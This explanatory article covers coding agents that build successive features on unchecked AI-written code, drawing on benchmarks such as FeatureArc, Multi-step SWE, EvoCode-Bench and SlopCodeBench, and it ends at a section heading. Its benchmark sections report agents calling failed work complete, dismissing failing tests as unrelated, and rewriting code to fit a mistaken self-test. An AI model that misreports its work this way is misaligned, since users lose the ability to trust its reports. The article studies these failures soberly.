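# Building software features on unchecked AI-generated code

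## What it means to build on unchecked AI-written code

Programmers release a first version of a program and then add features one at a time, each relying on code written earlier. Coding agents now do much of this work. A coding agent is a language model that carries out a request by reading a codebase (all the files that make up a program), editing the files and running commands by itself. The model works inside a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, which is a program that gives it tools, keeps track of its session and passes it instructions. The user asks for a feature, the agent reports that it has finished, and the user asks for the next one.

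This routine doesn't require anyone to find out whether the first feature works before the agent starts on the second. If nobody does, the second feature is built on unchecked work, meaning code that later code depends on and that has passed no check independent of the agent that wrote it. A check is any procedure that compares what the code does with what someone asked for, such as a test, a proof or a review. Agents do test their own code, but the check needs to be independent because an agent that has misread a request can write the same misreading into the test.

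Most figures on how much code AI now writes are self-reported. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that, by Google's own count, AI wrote 75% of the company's new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. Both companies sell coding models, so they have an incentive to report high shares. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports a lower share for developers at large. In a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking software, AI tools accounted for 42% of the code they committed, or saved to a project's history. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, cites SWE-chat, a collection of 13,000 real coding sessions. Agents wrote virtually all the committed code in 37% of them. These shares don't measure how much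 of the code anyone checked. In the Sonar survey, 96% of respondents did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing.

### A billing program in five stages

In an invented example, a small wholesaler asks a coding agent to build a billing program in five requests: line items, discounts, tax, invoices and a monthly report. Each request is a stage, and the agent builds each stage on the code from earlier ones. One piece of code depends on another if it uses the other's output, so any error in that output becomes an error in its input. Here, the tax calculation applies a rate to the discounted total, the invoices show both the discounted total and the tax, and the monthly report adds up the invoices.

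At the discount stage, the specification (the written statement of what the user wants) requires rounding the discounted total, but the agent rounds each line instead. If a customer orders twelve items at 0.99, each on its own line, with 15% off, the items come to 11.88. 85% of that is 10.098, so the customer should pay 10.10. The program takes 85% of 0.99, which is 0.8415, rounds it to 0.84 for each line, and charges 10.08 for the twelve lines.

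A test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The agent tests its own discount code, which is called a self-test, using an order of one item. One item at 0.99 with 15% off comes to 0.84 under either rounding method, so the test passes. Tests with two or three items would also have passed. The methods first differ at four items, where the right answer is 3.37 and the program gives 3.36. The agent reports success and builds the tax, invoices and report on the faulty discount code. An error of two cents per order leaves the monthly report short by 200 over 10,000 orders, and whoever looks for the cause will probably start with the report, three stages away from the error.

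A regression test would not have caught the wrong discount. A regression is behaviour that used to work until a later edit broke it, and teams rerun regression tests after each change to catch this, but the discount never worked. If someone writes the test by copying the program's current output, it will pass while the figure is 10.08 and fail when somebody corrects it. If the wrong discount makes the tax or invoice stage fail, it is an inherited defect, which is an error made in an earlier stage that causes a later stage to fail.

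An interface contract would not have caught it either. It fixes the exact names, parameters, return values and error messages that other code may rely on, but a function that must return an amount with two decimals satisfies the contract whether it returns 10.08 or 10.10. The wholesaler lacked an acceptance criterion, a statement of the observable behaviour a stage must show to count as done. A criterion such as "Twelve items at 0.99 with 15% off come to 10.10" would have been enough to catch the error.

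Somebody still has to apply the criterion in time. Teams often do this through a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the shared codebase that other people can read and test first. They can also set a gate, a rule that blocks the next stage or a merge until named checks have passed. If a stage fails at the gate, the team can have it repaired or order a rollback, which returns the code to the last state that passed its checks. A gate after the discount stage would have left the wholesaler with one function to correct. By the fifth stage, a rollback is a poor remedy because it throws away four stages of work. The last state that passed an independent check is the line items, if anyone checked those.

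### What the user says after a stage fails

How long the error lasts also depends on what the user tells the agent before the next request. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, distinguish four levels of delegation. At L1 the user tells the agent how to fix a failed stage, for example by adding up the lines first, then taking off the 15% and rounding once. At L2 the user only points out the failing behaviour, so the wholesaler would complain that twelve items come to 10.08 instead of 10.10. At L3 the user says only whether the stage passed, and the agent has to work out what is wrong with the discount. At L4 the user asks for tax without mentioning the discount.

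L1, L2 and L3 all require that somebody has run a check and knows the result. An L3 user need not understand the code at all, and could be replaced by an automatic gate that reports only "failed". At L4 the agent must discover for itself that anything is wrong, so the step from L3 to L4 seems bigger than any of the others. The levels don't measure how hard the features are or how much of the code the agent writes. A user could work at L2 for one stage and at L4 for the next, perhaps without noticing the change.

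FeatureArc tests agents at L4, on 73 tasks of 2 to 10 stages each. The agent receives one specification at a time and keeps the same session and files throughout. After each stage, a hidden gate runs two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests check the new behaviour. They fail on the reference code (a known correct version) from before the stage and pass on the reference code from after it. Pass-to-pass tests check for regressions and pass on both versions. The agent never learns the result, and a failed stage is not rolled back, so the next stage builds on it. A final gate tests the complete feature.

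The fail-to-pass requirement is a sensible filter, but a test can meet it and still miss errors. The wholesaler's one-item test would satisfy the requirement, since it fails while the program has no discounts and passes once a correct discount exists, yet it would also pass if the discount were rounded the wrong way.

Tencent's multi-stage evaluations had covered only L1 to L3. Its researchers first tried to make L4 tasks by splitting a single feature request into pieces, but the pieces behaved largely like separate tasks, and an error in one had little effect on the others. They therefore took stages from the histories of real projects, where a later stage shares on average 54.3% of its changed files with earlier ones. On these tasks, agents passed 62.7% of first stages and completed 28.5% of whole features.

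It is harder to say how often people work at L4. Wang and colleagues state that developers have begun to delegate successive extensions of a feature without checks in between, but they give no count. They do report that 43.5% of 8,728 coding episodes at Tencent contained a follow-up from the user, and that a model which labelled the first follow-ups classed 17.9% of them as extensions of functionality. These figures show that people ask agents to extend what the agents have just built, but not whether people looked at the code first.

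### Technical debt, verification debt and comprehension debt

Writers on this subject often call the accumulated problem a debt, and they use the word for several different things.

Technical debt is the oldest of these terms. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes financial software that a small team grew from a prototype, and compares shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team promptly pays it back with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest. Many people now use the term for a known shortcut that somebody will have to fix later, and *Managing Technical Debt* introduces it in much the same way. The wholesaler would take on such a debt by letting the agent write the 15% rate directly into the code because there is only one discount for now, and planning to replace it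 when there are more.

In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a 2009 video, Cunningham said he was never in favour of writing code poorly. By debt he meant code that reflects the programmers' current, partial understanding and that they rework as they learn more. If they only ever add features, the program ends up containing no understanding at all. Fowler's *Technical Debt* allows for both this meaning and the usual one, a known shortcut, by asking whether a team took on a debt deliberately and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. Defining technical debt as a known shortcut makes it easier to separate from newer, related concepts, but Cunningham's original idea was closer to them than that definition suggests.

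Verification debt is the backlog of code in use that nobody has yet checked. LeadDev credits the term to Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, though someone may have used it earlier. *Think in Context* (Chiang, 2025), a set of audience notes, places it in Vogels's closing keynote at Amazon's re:Invent conference, which SiliconANGLE (2025) covered on 5 December 2025. Vogels also used the term more broadly to mean that people reviewing machine-written code have to develop the understanding they would have gained by writing it.

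Sonar's *What is AI code verification debt?* gives the backlog meaning but also defines the term as a shortfall in code quality, which Sonar sells a product to close. The page distinguishes verification (checking whether the code meets a defined standard) from validation (checking whether it is the right software for the need). The wholesaler's error is a verification problem because the code does not match the specification. If the specification had required the wrong rounding, the code would have passed every check against it.

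Comprehension debt concerns code that nobody understands. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, attributes the term to Jason Gorman of Codemanship. Duncan (2025) quoted Gorman's definition on 4 November 2025, a month before the Vogels keynote: "Comprehension debt occurs when teams produce code faster than they can understand it." Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, describes it as the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code where people can inspect it, comprehension debt is in people's heads, as Ahmad points out, and it can grow even when the code is good and every test passes.

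Osmani thinks technical debt is usually a conscious trade, while teams mostly take on comprehension debt without choosing to, over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and another change was waiting. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) found developers who ran the code, saw that it worked and knowingly put off understanding it in order to keep moving. Both accounts can be true, and interviews will tend to turn up the deliberate cases, because people cannot describe a gap they have not noticed.

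The closely related term "cognitive debt" causes some confusion. It seems to come from a study by Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of 54 people in an experiment on essay writing. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the term to that study, which *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) dates to 2024. LeadDev says that Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, coined the term, but this appears to be wrong. Storey (2026) applied it to a team's loss of a shared theory of its software, in a post that many developers read. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of practitioners' writing, found that the number of pieces on the subject peaked the month after the post. Osmani treats cognitive debt and comprehension debt as the same thing, and for code they differ mostly in emphasis.

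The difference between verification debt and comprehension debt matters more in practice, because code can have one without the other. If the wholesaler adds the twelve-item test and has the agent correct the rounding until the test passes, that part of the discount code has been checked, but there may be nobody at the firm who can explain how it works. A programmer may also understand every line of a function without ever having run it.

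A lack of understanding also makes checking harder. Ahmad studied 621 diary entries by 207 students over an eight-week software project in which they could use AI tools freely. Some committed generated code that appeared to work without cross-checking it, and found the errors only when the program ran. Others could not recognise a wrong answer because they lacked the knowledge they had gone to the tool for. The diaries are weak evidence of how often professionals with coding agents have these problems, because the participants were students and mostly used chat assistants. But professionals can also miss errors because they lack knowledge. For example, a reviewer who does not know that the discount should be rounded only once has no reason to object to 10.08.

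## How later features inherit an unnoticed error

When the agent adds tax to the billing program, the rounding error from the discount stage can reach the new code in two ways. The tax function can call the faulty discount function, or the agent can copy the way that function rounds. At a tax rate of 20%, for example, the twelve-item order should come to 10.10 after the discount and 12.12 after adding 2.02 in tax.

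If the tax function calls the discount function, it receives 10.08. Tax on 10.08 is 2.016, which rounds to 2.02. This is the correct tax even though the input was wrong, so a test of the tax alone passes. The customer pays 12.10, which is two cents too little, and the error only shows up if someone checks the invoice total.

Agents also read existing code to see how a program does things. If the discount function rounds every line, the agent may round the tax on every line too. Tax on 0.84 is 0.168, which rounds to 0.17, so the tax on twelve lines comes to 2.04. The invoice then shows a subtotal of 10.08, tax of 2.04 and a total of 12.12. The total is right by luck, but the subtotal and the tax are both wrong. If somebody later corrects only the discount, the total rises to 12.14, and the correction seems to have caused the error.

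In both cases the agent assumed the existing code was correct. This is usually sensible in an established codebase, where people have relied on the old code for years and a request to add tax doesn't call for an audit of the discounts. It is much less sensible when the agent wrote the old code an hour ago and nobody has looked at it since. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) describe an example in *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark of long software projects. An agent was extending a library for point-cloud data, and its code produced NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specified 0. The agent accepted this because it matched the code from the previous release, and stopped work with more than three hours left.

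### What FeatureArc measured

The most detailed measurements of this process come from FeatureArc, which Wang and colleagues published as a preprint in October 2026. Its 73 tasks contain 263 stages from 53 repositories in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. The median stage changes 426 lines of source code in the reference version, and agents had up to four hours for each stage. Ten agents attempted every task, for a total of 730 runs, and none of them learned the results of the hidden tests.

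Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of whole features. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest, passed 52.1% and completed 17.8%. Across all ten agents, the success rate fell by more than half between the first stage and the whole feature.

This fall is striking, but it is poor evidence that errors spread. A feature fails if any one of its stages is wrong and stays wrong, whether or not the error affects anything else. Agents passed 62.7% of first stages, and when all earlier stages had passed, they passed the next one 70.1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 44.0% for a two-stage feature, and the agents in fact completed 44.4% of those. Success would have dropped by about as much if every error had stayed exactly where the agent made it. (The same multiplication gives about 15% for five stages, whereas agents completed only 1.5% of features with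 five or more, so the long features were probably harder in other ways as well.)

Agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of cases after passing a stage, but in only 22.6% after failing one. Once a run had failed a stage, on average 85.1% of its remaining stages failed too. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

Trying out a project's newest feature can miss errors elsewhere in the project. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for their last stage, 69 failed the test of the whole feature because something other than the latest addition didn't work.

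Wang and colleagues also examined why the later stages failed. Three language models read the record of each run and labelled it by majority vote. By these labels, 72.9% of failed later stages involved a defect from an earlier stage. The old defect explained the whole failure in 47.1% of failed later stages and part of it in 25.9%. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed anything wrong with its earlier work.

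The agents did notice the error in 50 stages, and repaired it in 34 of them. This suggests that their main weakness is in finding errors. They might still repair less than two-thirds of the errors they missed if someone pointed them out, because the errors an agent notices by itself may well be the obvious ones, which are often easy to fix.

To check the models' labels, the first author labelled a sample of stages without seeing their answers. The two sets of labels agreed on inheritance in all 90 comparisons, and on whether the agent had noticed an error in 56 of 60 comparisons. However, Tencent has an interest in the results. One of the ten agents runs on Hunyuan 4 Preview, the company's own unreleased model, which was also one of the three models that assigned the labels. It came third on whole features and left the smallest share of earlier failures unnoticed (90.2%), but I would not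 put much weight on its ranking because of Tencent's interest. The drop after a failed stage appears for every agent, including those from Tencent's competitors, and is measured with the hidden tests rather than the labels.

### Why the agents' own tests gave little warning

Agents usually stop once their own tests pass, as they did in 73.8% of stages in FeatureArc. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages where the last self-test failed and 50.4% of all stages. An agent's own tests were therefore a very weak predictor of whether its code would pass the hidden tests.

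The table separates stages by what happened before them. The right-hand column covers only stages that ended on a passing self-test.

| Previous stage | Passed the hidden tests, all stages | Passed the hidden tests, self-test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

A passing self-test raises the chance that a stage works by one or two percentage points, while knowing that the previous stage worked raises it by nearly fifty. A user who has run no independent check knows only the self-test result.

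Wang and colleagues found that the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in 68.4% of stages. Of those stages, 54.9% passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1% of stages where the checks covered only some criteria. The difference is still about 12 points when comparing agents on the same stage of the same task. Covering every criterion therefore seems worthwhile, but 45% of the stages where agents did so still failed.

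A test can cover a criterion and still check for the wrong answer. If the agent believes it should round every line, it can write a test that includes all twelve items but checks for 10.08. In 239 FeatureArc stages, the hidden tests failed even though the agent's checks covered every criterion, its last self-test passed, and the stage did not directly follow a failed one. In 54.4% of these stages, the agent had misread the specification or got the logic wrong. In another 24.3%, it had missed a case or implemented only part of the request.

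The hidden tests could have been at fault, for example by demanding behaviour that nobody had specified, so the first author checked 60 such stages by hand. In 34, a specification stated the behaviour outright. In 12 it followed from the specifications, and in 14 from the code the agent started with. This is one person's judgement, and he helped to build the benchmark, but unfair tests don't seem to explain much.

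Some of the errors were basic. Of the 1,304 stages that failed the tests of new behaviour, 236 failed because the hidden tests would not compile against the agent's code, and the agent caused all but 8 of these failures. Most often the code broke the interface contract, for example by leaving out a function or giving it the wrong parameters. About three-quarters of the missing names appeared in a specification the agent had already received.

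Agents also ignored failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. An agent can check this by running the same test on the code from before the stage. If the test fails there too, the new edits didn't cause the failure. Agents ran this check in only 23 of the 321 stages.

Even that check would not rule out an inherited defect, which by definition existed before the current stage. Suppose the agent runs an invoice test on the code from before the invoice stage and the discount comes out wrong. This shows that the invoice stage didn't introduce the error, but the discount is still wrong because of code the agent itself wrote two stages earlier. When earlier stages were never checked, an agent that finds a failure was already there has reason to look for its source in those stages.

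Agents also did not become more careful after a failed stage. This is what one would expect if they didn't know about the failure. For the nine agents that ran in Claude Code, the median number of tool calls (commands, edits and file reads) was 4% to 18% higher after a failed stage. Claude Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its calls for testing whether or not the previous stage had failed.

Zeng and colleagues found much the same in the messages agents write when they finish. In 52% of failed stages, the agent called the work complete and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, typically with about an hour left. Of the stages that agents called complete without reservation, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of all stages. Stronger models' reports are somewhat more trustworthy. Of the stages where Claude Opus 5.5 reported no problem,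 26% had failed, compared with 43% of all its stages.

A self-test can even introduce an error. In the same benchmark, an agent building a mail server wrote a test with one command's arguments in the wrong order. It then changed its code to match the test, although the standard that defines the command was in its workspace.

### Whether the earlier error causes the later failure

The gap between 70.2% and 22.6% does not prove that failed stages cause later failures, because some features are simply hard. In a project with confusing code and a long specification, an agent may well fail the discount and tax stages for the same reason, and would have failed the tax stage even with a perfect discount function.

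FeatureArc allows a fairer comparison because several agents attempted each stage. Wang and colleagues took the 109 stages that some agents had reached after a pass and others after a failure. They calculated both success rates for each stage, then averaged them across stages, so that each stage, hard or easy, had the same weight in both averages. The average success rate was 72.6% after a pass and 29.0% after a failure. Hard tasks therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

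However, stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage, and they would do better at the next one anyway. I doubt that this explains the whole remaining gap of 43.6 points. Over all stages, the best agent passed the tests of new behaviour 68.4% of the time and the worst 40.3%. Even if every pass at the previous stage had come from the best agent and every failure from the worst, the difference in their general ability would account for only about 28 points. The gap also appears within a single agent. Hunyuan 4 Preview's rate, for example, was 71.6% after a passed stage and 22.5% after a failed one.

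These comparisons hold either the task or the agent fixed, but never both. A generally good agent might still misunderstand a particular project, perhaps because it does not know a library the project uses. It would then fail several stages in a row even though no faulty code carried over between them. The labels suggest that this is not the main explanation, since they trace most later failures to a specific earlier defect, but they are judgements about causes rather than experimental evidence.

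Agents did much worse after failing an earlier stage, while the length of the work made less difference. When a session grows too long, the harness condenses the earlier part to make room, which can lose details. Later stages in which this had happened did 5 or 6 points worse than others with a similar number of tool calls. Among stages where everything earlier had passed, success was 75.0% when the specifications so far totaled 1,500 to 3,000 words, and 68.6% when they totaled at least 8,000. Success in these stages also showed no downward trend from the second stage to the fourth and beyond.

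Multi-step SWE, which Zeng and colleagues at the company Klavis AI released in November 2026, finds an even larger gap on longer projects. Its 69 tasks have 574 stages in total, between 5 and 15 per task, and each stage allows two to four hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it for four later versions of the language. Nine models attempted each task four times. As in FeatureArc, the agent continues with its own code after a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its stages but completed only 18.5% of its runs, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not completed by any model.

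In this benchmark, agents passed 70.2% of stages after a passed stage, the same figure as in FeatureArc, and 14.1% after a failed one. I would rely on the 14.1% figure less than on FeatureArc's equivalent because most of the tests for a stage also retest behaviour from earlier stages. An agent that writes flawless tax code on top of a wrong discount will fail the tax stage because the test checks the discount again. This is a reasonable way to grade a program, but one error can cause several stages to fail without making any of the new work harder.

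The other reason is that about a fifth of the stages ask the agent to make existing code faster. Correct code still fails such a stage if it is no faster than the reference solution, and this accounted for 88.2% of the failures. Slow code is not an error that the next stage inherits, so an agent that fails several such stages in a row may just be bad at making code fast. Zeng and colleagues do not report a comparison within the same task and stage, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain in such a comparison.

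### Giving the agent correct code to start from

To test whether an error affects later features, researchers could give an agent the same request twice, once on top of its own faulty code and once on top of correct code. If the agent adds tax successfully when the discount function is correct but fails when it is wrong, the cause is either the faulty function or chance. Repeating both attempts a few times would make chance a less likely explanation.

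The benchmark *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 tasks with 227 stages in total. In one condition, the agents built each stage on their own code. In the other, they started each stage from reference code that already satisfied all the earlier requests. Most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher from the reference code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.9% from reference code and 44.0% from its own. Of the stages that agents failed on their own code, they could solve 57.0% from the reference code.

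The 57.0% comes from a comparison that includes stages the agent never attempted on its own code, so it can't be read as the share of failures that inherited errors caused. When an agent building on its own code fails a stage, the run ends, and every later stage scores zero without an attempt. Shen and colleagues chose this rule because they want to know how long an agent can keep a program working, and they say they are not measuring recovery. Their counts add up to 3,342 runs that failed at some point, and each of those runs can contain only one failed stage that the agent attempted. The comparison covers 21,234 failed stages, so it seems that in about 84% of them the agent never tried to build the stage on its own code.

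The percentages fit this reading. From the third stage to the eighth, agents working from reference code passed between 52% and 57% of all stages. If most of the failed stages had never been attempted, we would expect agents to solve roughly the same share of them from reference code, and they solved 57.0%. At the first stage, where there is no earlier code to inherit, agents solved 15.0% of the failures on the other attempt, which gives some idea of how much is luck.

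An agent in EvoCode-Bench receives the next request only after its code passes the tests for every request so far. It therefore never builds on code that fails those tests, so the benchmark cannot measure the effects of doing so.

The benchmark only covers agents that build on their own code after it has passed. All 26 tasks have at least five stages. Across the first five, between 74% and 93% of the agent-task pairs that passed one stage also passed the next. These figures overstate the agents' ability, because each agent had four attempts and the weaker ones had already dropped out. With that caveat, the figures are consistent with FeatureArc's finding that agents can usually extend their own code when it works.

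None of the three benchmarks includes the experiment on code that failed its tests. Zeng and colleagues list a comparison with reference code as future work. Until someone does it, FeatureArc's comparison within the same task and stage is the best evidence from these benchmarks. I think it is strong evidence that inherited errors do real damage. The size of the damage is less certain, and is probably somewhat smaller than 43.6 points because the stronger agents had passed more often.

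### Errors in the conversation and errors in the code

A failed stage leaves faulty code in the files and the agent's mistaken reasoning and answers in the conversation, which the model reads again when it works on the next stage. FeatureArc keeps both the files and the conversation from one stage to the next, so either might contribute to the later failures.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied the conversation alone, without code. The researchers gave language models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured how well it did at turn 100.

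In the experiment, a turn counted as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the model's previous total was 40 when it should have been 50, and the next number was 7, then 47 was correct. A wrong total doesn't make the next sum any harder, so if the model makes more mistakes after earlier errors, the errors in its history must be the cause.

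The more errors the researchers planted, the more mistakes the models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a page of wrong answers. Long conversations also reduced accuracy when every earlier answer was correct. The largest models had almost overcome that problem at 100 turns, but they had not overcome self-conditioning. Removing older turns from the conversation helped, but asking models to check their earlier answers did not cure self-conditioning.

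The Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, were an important exception. They did equally well at turn 100 even when all their earlier answers were wrong, possibly because their earlier reasoning had been deleted from the conversation, so they approached each turn afresh. Since people commonly use such models for coding, one might hope that the problem has gone away.

*Contextual Drag* (2026), however, reports that wrong solutions in the context push reasoning models towards errors with a similar structure, even when the model is told that the solution is wrong. Training models against the effect and cleaning up the context both reduced it, but neither restored performance to the level of a fresh start. The two results may be compatible, because a wrong solution contains a whole line of reasoning for a model to imitate and a wrong total does not. Code from an earlier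 stage is surely more like the wrong solution.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to coding agents. Sinha and colleagues read records of agents failing at three other kinds of task, and judged that about 20% of failures in answering research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated housework resembled self-conditioning. They point out that such judgements are subjective, and none of these tasks involved building on earlier code.

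The distinction affects what to do after a failed stage. Starting a new session clears the conversation, but the discount function still returns 10.08, and the agent will read the faulty code as soon as it opens the file and may copy it. Correcting the function mid-session repairs the file, but the agent can still see its old explanation of why every line needs rounding. It seems safest to correct the code first and then start a new session, although none of these studies tested that combination on a coding project.

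### Inherited defects and regressions

Wang and colleagues found that regressions, a common worry in long projects, were fairly rare in FeatureArc by two measures. Among runs in which every stage had passed the tests of its new behaviour, 7.3% ended with a program that failed the same kind of test for the whole feature, as would happen if the discount was correct and adding invoices broke it. Among runs whose finished feature worked, 3.3% had broken something that was in the program before the feature, such as an older customer list in the billing program.

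Both percentages leave out the runs that went wrong in other ways, and agents may well break more in those runs. They therefore can't be fairly compared with the 52.9% of all runs in which inherited defects caused at least one later stage to fail. A closer comparison is the share of all runs that ended with some older behaviour broken, whether or not the new feature worked, and at 11.1% it is still far lower.

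FeatureArc's stages mostly add to a feature, but real users also change their minds. Shen and colleagues included stages that correct or overturn an earlier request, and classified the failures in stages that agents had attempted. Regressions made up 2.4% of failures in stages that added new behaviour and 11.2% in stages that corrected existing behaviour. In stages that overturned an earlier decision, 14.9% of failures came from old behaviour that the agent had left in place. If the wholesaler later decides to round every line after all, the agent will have to find each function that rounds the total, including any that copied the rule without calling the discount code.

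## How code that passes its tests becomes harder to extend

Even if the wholesaler had tested every stage properly and the billing program had always given the right answers, the next feature could still take more work than it should. If the agent put the discount, tax and invoice rules into one long function, adding a second tax rate means editing that function in several places without breaking the rest. Tests of the current behaviour don't reveal this problem, because the program already does everything people have asked of it.

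*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an early design decision can make a program harder to extend. An agent builds a command-line tool for searching source code in stages. The first stage covers only Python files and searches for exact text or simple text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds searches that follow the structure of the code, such as finding every call to a function whatever its arguments. The fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes rules for Python into every part of the program can pass the first stage, but it has to rewrite those parts when the second and fifth stages add languages. If it had kept the language-specific code in one place, most of the new code could have gone there.

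The agent doesn't know what later stages will require, so preparing for more languages may be wasted work. A user who only ever wants Python is better off with the simpler program. The first specification in this task does contain a hint, because it lets each search rule list its languages but allows only one value, "python". Real users may give no hint, and then even a good programmer will sometimes have to rewrite code that made sense at the time.

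### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues calculate two scores, erosion and verbosity, to follow a program's structure from stage to stage. Both run from 0 to 1, and neither depends on whether the program works.

Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a standard count of the independent paths through a function. A function that runs straight from top to bottom scores 1, and each condition or loop adds roughly one more. The researchers then give each function a mass:

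mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose the billing program has three functions. The invoice function has a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, so its mass is 12 × 6 = 72. The discount and tax functions each have a complexity of 4 and 9 lines, so each has a mass of 4 × 3 = 12. The total mass is 96. Only the invoice function is above the threshold, so erosion is 72 / 96 = 0.75.

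Because of the threshold, one added condition can sharply change the score of a small program. If the invoice function had a complexity of 10 and the same length, erosion would be 0, because no function would exceed 10. One more condition would raise it to 0.73. In a program with hundreds of functions, a single condition changes the score much less.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Some of these patterns come from complaints on social media, so the score partly reflects taste.

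A run by Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates rising erosion. Over eight stages of a resource-management program, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 and from a complexity of 13 to 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to about 1,425. In the first stage, the function read the user's options with a standard library. By the last stage, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches. The agent never moved the repeated code into a shared function.

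### How the programs changed from stage to stage

The May 2026 revision of SlopCodeBench has 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models on it, all writing Python. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the structure, and it cannot see the tests. Each stage starts without the earlier conversation, so the agent inherits only the code.

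No model solved any problem completely. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of stages when the tests from earlier stages also had to pass, and 28.1% when only the tests for each new stage counted. Later models have barely improved on the stricter score. In November 2026, the highest on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard was 16.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, which is three more stages out of 196 than GPT-5.5 passed. Snorkel AI helped to fund the benchmark.

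Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. The last stage of a problem cost on average 2.2 times as much as the first.

Human-written programs also get messier, so Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 Python repositories, using up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
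|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in the human repositories. However, the two groups contain different kinds of program. The repositories are maintained projects, some with millions of lines, while the agents wrote small tools from scratch in a few sittings. A person who wrote the same tools without knowing the later requests might also score worse than an established library. The comparison therefore shows that agents' code differs from maintained open-source code, but not how a person would have done on the same task. The last row also shows that verbosity rose almost as often in the human repositories.

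Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem either. Snorkel AI lists an erosion of 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting and 0.70 at medium effort, compared with 0.49 for the older GPT-5.5. Its verbosity figures are harder to use because they are inconsistent. Astra's verbosity at the highest setting is listed as 0.158, which would be better than the average human repository, but in the same table wasteful-code patterns match 82.6% of its lines. Verbosity includes those lines under the page's definitions, so it can't be lower than 0.826.

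The data offer little evidence that the eroded structure made later stages fail and cost more. Across runs, a program's erosion had practically no correlation with its pass rate at the next stage (−0.018) and only a weak one with the cost of that stage (0.167). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. Costs may therefore have risen largely because the programs got longer and the agent had more to read. A well-organised program would have grown too, but SlopCodeBench doesn't include one for comparison.

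### Asking the agent for cleaner code

To get better code, Orlanski and colleagues tried two sets of instructions on three GPT models. One, called anti-slop, told the models to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, unnecessary checks and similar problems. The other told them to plan first, write a simple solution and then improve its structure.

According to the paper's abstract, the anti-slop instructions reduce initial erosion and verbosity by "up to a third". This is about right for verbosity, where the largest reduction reported in the body of the paper is 34.8%, but far too low for erosion, where it is 62.3%. Averaged over whole runs, erosion also fell by more than a third, by 34% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 45% for GPT-5.4 and 58% for GPT-5.5, while verbosity fell by 28% to 36%.

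The instructions did much less to slow the decline. Scores still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per stage, about as fast as before. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop instructions, whose programs ended slightly cleaner than they began. The programs did start out cleaner with the instructions, which is an advantage if the project is short.

Cleaner code also didn't help the agents pass more stages. The strict pass rate fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop instructions and 3.6 points with the planning instructions, and each stage cost about 12% more. GPT-5.5's rate fell the most, from 14.8% to 9.2% and 8.2% respectively. Each combination had only one run, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Still, if better structure made the later stages much easier, these results would probably show some sign of it. The improvement in scores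 is also unsurprising, since the instructions named several of the things the scores measure.

### Whether the structure makes later work fail

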